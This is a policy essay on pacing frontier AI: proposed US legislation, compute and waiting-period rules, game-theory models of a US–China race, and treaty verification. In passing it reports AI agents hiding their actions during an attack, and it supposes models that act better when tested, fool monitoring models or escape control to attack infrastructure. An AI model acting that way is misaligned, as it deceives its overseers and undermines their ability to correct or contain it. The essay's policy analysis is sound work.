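A bill from Sanders and Casar would require companies to submit a plan before developing a model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar also threaten companies with the "corporate death penalty" in a one-page summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. That penalty usually means the government dissolves the company.

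The pause would cover nearly every new frontier model, since Epoch AI estimates that even the original GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. Inspectors could enforce it fairly easily, because training runs of that size need a lot of chips and electricity. But the threshold would become less effective over time. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, then in two years a developer could stay just below the threshold and still build a model that would take eight times as much compute today.

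The permanent ban would be harder to enforce because it defines superintelligence so broadly. According to Stan, a system could qualify even if it didn't beat the best humans, or beat any human at nearly all tasks. A court might decide that a model already qualifies if it outperforms an ordinary person at most written work. The definition in the early summary was even broader, covering systems that only match people across a wide range of tasks.

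The bill also lists "precursor characteristics" of superintelligence, such as the ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Roll Call reports that the bill bans systems with these characteristics, but Stan describes one of them, the ability to modify its own functions, as a warning sign. An outright ban on models that can deceive people might cover existing models, because OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they were doing during the Hugging Face attack.

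Nobody can say how much time the pause would gain, because it would last until the government had staffed a new department. A president who disliked the pause could hire quickly and issue weak rules, while a Senate that liked it could prolong it by refusing to confirm anyone to run the department. The pause might last months or years, so researchers could not plan their safety work around it. A fixed minimum length would solve part of this problem.

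Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Some people who want limits think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

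### Amodei's five principles

Amodei rejects a pause but also wants a law. In November, Amodei outlined legislation with five principles, most of which Lifland quotes in detail:

1. Risk assessment. A company must assess the risks of a frontier model each time it begins to train one or to use one internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, must test frontier models.
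3. Embedded evaluators. Outsiders get roughly the same access as employees, so that they can check whether a company's safety practices are adequate and work as it claims.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company must wait before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones.
5. Pacing the frontier. Amodei's preferred method is to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

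The requirement to assess models before internal use closes the gap left by rules that cover only released models. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training and internal use through a clear process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions.

Assessments, tests and evaluators gain time only if a company has to fix what they find before it continues. They matter for pacing mainly because the other limits depend on them. For example, an official can enforce a waiting period only if someone inside the company can see which models its researchers are using.

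Amodei would let states pass stricter laws than the federal government's, and would keep companies liable for harm even if they had followed the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. Keeping companies liable makes sense because a regulator will miss some dangers, and a company that could escape lawsuits by passing an official test would have little reason to look for those dangers itself.

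Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for a law. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, and it postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable.

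Amodei hopes that competitors will copy such steps. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this trick but considers the strategy behind it a bad deal, because Anthropic has to stay at the front to influence its rivals most, and that makes everyone race faster toward superintelligence. He also calls the safety standard Anthropic is setting "woefully inadequate".

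### Waiting periods

Amodei thinks it would be dangerous to let AI models build their successors without human involvement, and he wants the law to set a limit somewhere short of that. He suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

A waiting period delays the next model by less than its own length, because researchers can keep working with the old model in the meantime. If the new model makes research g times as fast as the old one, then:

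delay to the next model = waiting period × (1 − 1/g)

Suppose the next model would take six months to build with the old model's help. If g is 1.5, it would take four months with the new model's help. Under a three-month waiting period, researchers do half of the work with the old model. The other half then takes two months with the new one, so the next model arrives after five months instead of four. If g were 3, the delay would be two months. A waiting period therefore slows research most when each new model speeds it up most, which is also when people most need the time. If new models barely help with research, the rule delays a company very little.

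The delays add up over several models. Lifland's group has estimated the total with a computer model of AI progress:

| Limit | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimates for the longer waiting period assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that improved its models in many small steps might never have to wait. The estimates for 14 days assume that the rule stays in force the whole time AI is speeding up its own development, but Anthropic has only announced an experiment.

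All these figures are also medians of wide distributions, so the real delay could easily be much shorter or longer. They depend on how much each new model speeds up research, which even METR found hard to estimate from inside Anthropic. The estimates are more useful for comparing limits than for predicting dates. By these estimates, two weeks is a small but real delay, and even 90 days is far less than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones.

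To check compliance, an evaluator with access to internal records could find out which model a company's researchers use. Determining what they use it for is harder. Anthropic's rule applies only to capabilities research, so safety researchers can use the new model immediately. This gives them a useful head start, but it also gives the company a reason to label a project safety research when it is also capabilities research. Anthropic's own work on supervising stronger models would be difficult to classify.

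### Postponing a training run

Anthropic postponed pretraining mainly to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief could copy to steal the model, and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

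Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of the run will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic continued its research, so the run can start with better methods than it would have had six weeks earlier. The company can also use the idle chips for other experiments, as researchers at OpenAI did after it restricted work on Astra.

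Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because they are measuring different things. A company can lose customers if its product comes out six weeks late, even if the most dangerous models arrive almost on schedule. The delay may also be worthwhile whether or not it slows AI progress, because Anthropic could use the six weeks to protect people by making its model much harder to steal.

### Limits on research compute

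Lifland prefers to cap the compute that companies use for AI research. One way to do this is to reserve most of a company's compute for other purposes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes an example from the AI Futures Project in which at least 70% of a company's compute must go to serving customers and at least 25% to safety research that the company publishes. At most 5% would be left for making models more capable.

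Such a rule starts to work immediately and doesn't require anyone to judge how dangerous a model is. Companies could also keep selling their existing products, and might have more compute for them. An inspector would need to know how much compute a company has and what the company uses it for. Requiring companies to publish their results helps, because outsiders can see whether a quarter of total compute has produced anything that looks like safety research.

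Companies could get around a percentage cap by labeling capabilities research as safety research, letting an affiliated "customer" do research for them, or buying more chips. If a company's compute quadruples in a year, 5% of the new total equals 20% of the old one. A cap on the absolute amount of research compute would prevent this growth in research compute, but regulators would need to lower it as algorithms improved.

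### Proof of safety first

Amodei would rather hold back a model that becomes dangerously capable until its developer has made it safe enough. This causes no delay if safety work keeps up, and it stops a dangerous model even if the model was trained with very little compute. But somebody has to decide what counts as safe enough.

The AI Futures Project has described a strict numerical version, in which outside assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe and the government would cap it at, for example, 1% a month. If three companies each stayed exactly at that cap for a year, the total risk would still be about 30% (1 − 0.99^36).

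No assessor can reliably tell a 1% risk from a 3% one. In the large survey of AI researchers, changing the wording of the question doubled the median estimate. The assessors might also depend on the companies for future work, and the models might behave better when they recognise a test. Lifland doesn't think governments should pace AI this way at present. He still wants them to have the power to block dangerous models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks for everyone else.

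The time this approach gains depends on how fast safety research progresses. A fault that researchers can fix in a month delays the model by a month, and one that nobody knows how to fix delays it indefinitely.

### Six rules in one model

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares six possible rules for a developer that divides its compute between customers, capabilities research and safety research:

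| Rule | What the developer must do | What an inspector must check |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for customers | Use all compute to serve customers for a fixed time | That no compute trains or improves models |
| Pause for safety | Move all compute from capabilities research to safety research for a fixed time | That capabilities research has stopped and the safety research is genuine |
| Compute floors | Reserve minimum shares for customers and safety research | How the developer classifies its compute |
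| Safety floor | Move compute from customers to safety research, and leave capabilities research alone | How the developer classifies its compute |
| Model lag | Use only older models in capabilities research | Which models the researchers use |
| Risk ceiling | Slow down whenever the monthly risk of catastrophe would exceed a cap | The risk itself |

Gan's scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual work. Following the AI Futures Project, he assumes that this takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Without any rule, half of the compute goes to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and total compute doubles every six months.

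Research speed depends on the square root of research compute, so four times the compute makes research twice as fast. Gan gives formulas for the resulting delays. Here are the results for a 12-month pause at the start, and for compute floors that leave 7.7% of compute for capabilities research:

| When the developer would reach the milestone at full speed | Delay from the pause | Delay from the compute floors |
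|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 11.5 months | 1.4 months |
| Month 9 | 8.1 months | 8.4 months |
| Month 18 | 5.2 months | 12.0 months |

The delay from the pause shrinks because the developer resumes with four times as much compute and partly catches up. The delay from the floors keeps growing because they stay in force. In this scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, so a single early pause gains the least time during the most dangerous period. An early pause can still reduce the risk substantially if safety researchers use the freed compute. A 12-month pause of this kind that starts in the second month cuts the risk from 75% to 20%.

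A government might want to promise both that the monthly risk will never exceed a ceiling and that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a foreign rival take the lead. Gan asks when it can keep both promises. In his scenario, without safety research, the final AI system would pose about 57 times the risk that the ceiling allows. Researchers would have to halve that risk almost six times. Even with all of the developer's compute, each halving takes 2.9 months, so they need at least 17 months. They have 30 months before the deadline, which is the normal 18 plus the 12 months of permitted delay.

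That seems like plenty of time if safety research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's figures imply. At half that productivity, researchers would need more than 34 months, and no rule could keep both promises. Keeping both requires at least 57% of the assumed productivity, and at exactly 57% no compute is left for building the AI.

Gan found a plan that cuts the risk of catastrophe to 8% or less if safety research is at least 69% as productive as he assumes. The developer spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows its original development schedule a year late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it can keep to that schedule with one eighth of its compute and use the rest for safety. But customers get nothing for two and a half years, and a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in spending commitments could hardly survive that without outside money.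 If safety research is fully as productive as Gan assumes, a milder version leaves some compute for customers.

### Which rule suits which uncertainty

A fixed pause or a fixed division of compute makes the dates predictable but leaves the risk uncertain. A risk ceiling makes the risk predictable, but the length of the delay then depends on how productive safety research is. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling delays AI by 12 months if safety research is as productive as he assumes, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A government that mainly fears falling behind a rival should therefore fix the compute shares, while one that mainly fears a catastrophe and can wait should prefer a ceiling.

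A slowdown can increase the risk of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing. Some of the danger comes from building a stronger model and some from each month that people run a dangerous one, and slower progress means more months with each model. Under that assumption about safety research, Gan's compute floors raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points and the model lag raises it by 16.8. The lag adds more risk because most of the extra time comes near the end, when the models are most dangerous. But Gan's lag is 21 months, so this isn't a strong argument against waiting 60 to 90 days.

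Gan also tried ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works. Compute floors lowered the risk in all ten, by 15 to 71 points, and so did the pause for safety, by 21 to 68 points. The effect of the risk ceiling ranged from a 74-point reduction to a 24-point increase, and that of the model lag from a 36-point reduction to a 12-point increase. So if nobody knows how productive safety research will be, the safest choice in his model is to move compute into it early.

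Waiting to pause is sometimes better. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive, and half of what researchers learn from the first model no longer helps with the last, the best time to start a one-year pause is after about nine months. But waiting until then lowers the final risk only from 30% to 27%, a small gain for a plan that relies on someone stopping later, when there is more money to lose.

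These results are more useful for comparing the rules than for predicting what would happen. Gan assumes that developers obey and that inspectors can measure the risk, and he calls his figures judgements rather than estimates. When he repeated the analysis with an initial risk of 5% to 25% instead of 75%, safety research had to be just as productive as before, but he had also lowered the ceiling in proportion. Someone who thinks the risk is only 5% may not want such a strict ceiling, and a looser one would be easier to stay under.

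The 12-month deadline is also an assumption. The AI Futures Project thinks the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If the rival needed only six months, no rule could keep both promises unless safety research were at least 72% as productive as Gan assumes, instead of 57%.

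## Would a country that slows down be overtaken, and could an agreement prevent it?

A government that wants its developers to slow down has to guess how soon a foreign rival would catch up. For the United States that rival is China, and President Trump objects to a slowdown mainly because he fears China would take the lead. He told reporters in September that the US was ahead, that he wanted to keep it that way and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026).

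*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) breaks the argument for racing into four assumptions. The first is that companies can build AGI soon. The second is that a country that controls AGI while its competitors don't will have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it will be strong enough to dominate all of them. The third is that it matters a great deal which country gains this advantage, and the fourth is that some other country is already racing or probably will. If all four are true, a cautious country that slows down lets a less cautious one gain the advantage. Most people who make this argument fear that an authoritarian government would use it to end free elections and make its surveillance permanent far beyond its own borders.

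Amodei shares this fear. He warned in his September essay that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Beijing dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that confrontation and malicious competition "will only disrupt the process of global AI governance".

The Chinese complaint has some basis. Amodei wants progress to slow down while the United States stays ahead, and the US government restricts the chips that China can buy. To Beijing, this can easily look like a request to stay in second place. But China's leaders seem to accept that the danger itself is real. At the White House in September, Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*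 (2026)).

### How large is the American lead?

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate that the best American models are around seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought that if the US paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. At the rate METR measured in November, the length of tasks that models can finish nearly quadruples in seven months. If Chinese models follow the same path, they can now finish tasks that take about ten hours, while the best American models can finish tasks that take a working week.

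A seven-month lead can last much longer than seven months if the leader keeps moving:

months until overtaken = lead / (rival's speed − leader's speed)

If the United States slowed to half the present pace and China kept going at full speed, China would close a seven-month gap in 14 months (7 / 0.5). If China managed only 80% of the present pace, it would need about 23 months (7 / 0.3).

China would probably slow down somewhat without an American leader to follow. A follower can copy published methods, hire people who know what worked, train its own model on the answers of a better one (distillation), or steal, all of which help it catch up but not overtake. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that the White House accused Chinese entities in a spring memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to take frontier AI from American companies.

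The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads its rival by four to eight months, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. That implies the rival would advance at between one third and two thirds of the current American pace. If the true figure is one half, the United States could slow to half its current pace and never be overtaken.

So the United States seems able to slow down modestly without losing its lead. Even the longer waiting periods that Amodei suggests would delay it by at most about five months by Lifland's estimates, which is less than the lead. It could manage the one or two years that Amodei hopes for alone only if China turned out to be quite slow, or if something else held China back.

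Chip export controls are supposed to do that. The most advanced Nvidia chip Chinese companies can legally buy is the second-tier H200, and they need a licence for it. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Four days later, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips. He said its chip industry was "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

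If Bessent is right about the chips, copying and good engineering must be making up for a lot of missing hardware, because the gap between the models is only about seven months. The controls may still have worked, since the gap might have been smaller without them. They should also matter more if AI takes over AI research, because compute would then set much of the pace.

The controls could make a treaty harder to verify. Chinese commentators told Asia Times in July that more American curbs would only push Chinese firms toward self-sufficiency. A few companies now make nearly all advanced chips, which would help inspectors keep track of them under a treaty. If China builds a complete chip industry of its own, the United States will no longer be able to track China's supply this way and will need China's permission to inspect its factories.

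### When is racing the best choice?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to work out whether two countries should race. Each country either races or holds back, and they score how good each outcome is for each country. The first four rows below are theirs. The last row adds a case they mention but leave out of their tables, in which a race between the two is worse for each country than losing to the other.

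| What one assumes | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Race | Race |
| A two-sided race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Race | Race |
| Winning is also worth less | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Either | Race |
| Cooperation also brings benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Hold back | Race |
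| A two-sided race is worse than losing | 3 | 4 | 0 | −1 | Race | Hold back |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

In the second row, a two-sided race is more dangerous, but racing is still the best choice. It scores 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. The danger alone therefore doesn't give a selfish country in this game a reason to hold back, as long as losing would be even worse. People who warn about the dangers of a race often assume that it does.

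In the third row, winning is worth less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would let one country dominate the others. A country might need to be many generations ahead, and a rival that saw this coming could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. A very fast race also makes it more likely that the winner loses control of its own AI, which would leave nobody with the advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant, because it never does worse than holding back and sometimes does better.

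The result finally changes in the fourth row, where holding back together is worth 5. The game is now about trust, like Carlsmith's example of two rival developers. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, a country should hold back too when:

5p > 3p + 1 × (1 − p)

This is true if p is more than one third. But if cooperation were worth 3.5 instead of 5, p would have to be more than two thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of their numbers to matter, but this change doubles the threshold without altering the order. The conclusion therefore depends on judging both that mutual restraint is better than winning and that the other side will probably go along with it. Someone who believes that "whoever wins AI, wins" rejects the first judgment.

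In the last row, a country should hold back if it expects its rival to race, because a two-sided race would be a disaster even for the winner. This is still risky because it is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses. Each country gains by convincing the other that it will race no matter what. With these numbers, a country should race if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to hold back. If both think so, both race and get the worst outcome. When restraint is also worth 5 and winning only 3, holding back is best whatever the rival does. The safest situation is therefore one in which both governments fear the race and neither expects to gain much from winning it.

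Penalties can make holding back the better choice even for governments that value winning highly. Suppose the second row describes both countries' beliefs, but sanctions from other countries would cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5. Holding back is then best if the rival is more than 67% likely to do the same. With the first row's less dangerous race, the threshold would be 80%. So fear of a race makes countries more willing to hold back, but only if there is some penalty for starting one.

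The game leaves out that real governments can watch each other and adjust, that companies do most of the racing, and that a country can slow down by degrees. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also stress that a country's choice affects what its rival does. They argued in 2025 that no real race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI and many companies were publishing their models. On their view, if the United States started racing, it could prompt China to do the same. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, which is the situation defenders of racing think they are in.

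In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed relying on threats instead of trust. Each power should be ready to sabotage any rival's attempt to build superintelligence, so that none of them tries. This could buy time, but attacks can destroy data centres, not algorithms. If data centres became too secure for hackers and saboteurs, the only threat left would be missiles, and a government might then attack a nuclear power because it had wrongly guessed what a data centre was being used for.

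### What a treaty would ban

The most detailed proposal for an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that eventually includes nearly every country. They think a deal between only those two would hold for perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. The agreement's limits could last for decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely.

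| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10^22 operations | Free |
| Owning more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent | Only in monitored facilities |
| Research that leads toward superintelligence or makes cheating easier | Banned or monitored |
| Running existing AI models | Allowed, with checks on how the chips are used |

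The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The training cap is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took four times as much compute as the cap would allow. No company could train a new frontier model under these rules.

Governments would first locate existing chips by combining sales records, electricity use, mandatory reports and their own spying, and would track new chips from the few factories that make them. Inspectors would then check whether each large cluster was running an old model for customers or training a new one. At first, they would need physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do more of the checking. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests chips that stop after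 a set amount of computation or need a licence renewed regularly, though it notes that much of this hardware isn't ready.

A cap on compute would not be enough. If algorithms keep improving at the rate Epoch AI estimates, within about four and a half years a developer at the cap could match a model that takes 100 times as much compute today. An agreement may have to last decades, so a fixed cap would not limit capabilities for long enough. Regulators could keep lowering the cap, but eventually the training runs they had to detect would be small enough to hide. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that improves algorithms.

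Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed agreement the world would give up whatever benefits stronger AI would have brought, the United States would give up its lead, and inspectors might leak company or military secrets. A system that monitors chips and researchers everywhere could also help an authoritarian government, although they think the present course carries more of that risk. Their argument for accepting these drawbacks depends on a high estimate of the danger. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% instead of 10% would be right to find the drawbacks too great.

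### Could inspectors catch secret research?

New ideas are much easier to hide than large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites evidence that developers worked out about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100s, or around 10^21 operations. The proposed treaty would let anyone own sixteen of these chips without monitoring. At half their maximum speed, sixteen chips can do 10^21 operations in about a day and a half, but would need about four years to reach the training cap.

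This gap gives inspectors their best chance. A secret group might test its ideas on a few hidden chips, but it would eventually want a large cluster to build a strong model. Inspectors who review the code for every training run on the monitored clusters can look for methods that nobody had published before the ban. A small hidden laboratory would also miss the ideas that work only at large scale.

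Scher lists 28 ways to enforce a ban on research. Many are already used in other industries. Inspectors could work full time inside AI companies, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. Governments could pay whistleblowers, as the US financial regulator does by giving them 10% to 30% of the fines it collects. AI models could read a company's code and report only possible violations, which would protect the company's other secrets, but this would work only if companies couldn't fool the models.

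The number of people to watch is manageable. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers matter for frontier AI. He guesses that a ban would cut worldwide effort to 1–10% of its former level, because most people obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. If algorithms improved in proportion to effort, a hundredfold gain that would otherwise take four and a half years would take 44 years even at 10%.

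But this calculation assumes that people do the research. Once AI can do it alone, a secret project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model, and there may be no whistleblower to come forward. For this reason, Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem. Claude already led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development in August, so such an agreement gets harder to enforce the longer governments wait. It also gets harder to enforce if capable models spread before the ban.

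Enforcement could also cause harm. Some of Scher's methods involve lie detectors, sting operations and software that monitors researchers' computers. He warns that governments could misuse such powers to suppress opponents or legitimate science. A treaty that covered only large training runs would need these methods much less, but it would not last as long.

### Missiles and germs

Past arms control suggests that countries keep agreements when they can detect cheating and a little cheating wouldn't help much. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers each, met both conditions. Satellites could photograph silos and airfields, inspectors could visit, and the treaty barred each side from interfering with the other's monitoring. Each side could still destroy the other after the cuts, so hiding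 a few missiles would have gained it little. The reductions took place, with Russia taking over the Soviet Union's obligations.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 met neither condition very well. A laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, and the treaty has no inspections. The United States had already decided it could do without germ weapons, but Soviet leaders saw more value in them. They signed the treaty and then secretly expanded their programme, which Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

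| Activity | How easily others can detect it | Military value of cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles (START) | Easily | Low, because both sides kept plenty | Both sides made the cuts |
| Biological weapons | Hardly at all without inspections | Moderate, and higher in Soviet eyes | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| Large AI training runs | Fairly easily today | Possibly very high | No agreement yet |
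| AI research | With difficulty | Possibly very high | No agreement yet |

A cap on training runs resembles START in the first respect, and a ban on research resembles the germ treaty. Both look worse than START in the second, because a secret lead in AI could be worth far more than a few extra missiles. The doubts about decisive advantage matter most here. If a country needs to be many generations ahead to dominate its rivals, a small hidden project poses little threat, and the agreement can survive some cheating. If a lead of a few months is enough, almost no inspection system would be good enough.

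However, a superintelligence that nobody can control has no military value. If both governments came to believe that a secret project would produce one, they would have much less reason to cheat and might not need perfect inspections.

### When the limits would end

Russia suspended its participation in New START, the successor to START, before the treaty expired. So even a treaty whose compliance both sides can verify lasts only as long as they want it to, and before governments agree to join one, they will ask how they can leave.

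Finke compared START with other treaties on warships, nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence and the environment. None of them sets out a test for when it has achieved its purpose and should end. They mostly explain how a dissatisfied member can withdraw. An AI agreement needs such a test, because its limits are supposed to end once stronger AI is safe.

It is hard to write a good test for when the limits should end. An expert panel could judge whether the risk has fallen far enough, but governments may not want to hand it that decision. They could wait for a period without serious AI accidents, but somebody who wanted the limits to continue could cause one, and a lack of accidents with weak models is poor evidence about strong ones. A fixed end date is clear and familiar, but it lets companies build up an overhang for the day the limits expire.

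Finke therefore recommends a compromise in which the limits last five years while a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or end them. This seems to give a lot of power to a country that wants to go ahead, since it could refuse every proposal and wait for the agreement to lapse. The 2025 statement on superintelligence instead calls for a ban that stays in force until people agree to lift it. That is safer if the danger is real, but it would be harder to get governments to sign it.

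A member could also leave early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one. But four months is less than the current American lead. If the United States gave notice and had kept its chips and researchers ready, China would have little time to respond. A longer notice period would give members more time to prepare for another member's withdrawal, but it would also delay their response to a country outside the agreement.

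### What governments have agreed so far

Many governments asked for more control over AI at the United Nations in September. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that a UN-backed scientific panel warned on 21 September that existing safeguards were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face attack. The same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. A day later, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Altman and Amodei then told the Security Council that countries should cooperate on common testing standards and incident reporting.

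None of this is binding, and the 22 countries can't slow frontier AI development themselves, because the companies driving it are American and Chinese. But they could matter later, since an agreement between the US and China would need other countries to keep secret projects off their territory.

Trump and Xi took a more practical step in Washington that week by creating a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreeing on "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese government confirmed both in almost the same words. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts still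 thought such steps important.

The channel could be very useful in an emergency. If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese power stations, Washington could quickly say it hadn't ordered the attack and share what it knew about stopping it. But the channel doesn't limit what either country builds, and each government decides for itself what to report.

Bessent said in November that the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This may be the more important step, because two governments can't agree to stop at a dangerous level of capability unless they measure it the same way.

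Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said they both wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". He also said that day that he wouldn't allow strong regulations to suppress the technology. The Commerce Department had tightened the chip controls three days earlier.

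The two governments are therefore willing to talk about accidents and weapons, but neither has offered to slow down if the other does. Trump and Xi could start to define those guardrails in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they plan to meet for a fourth time this year.
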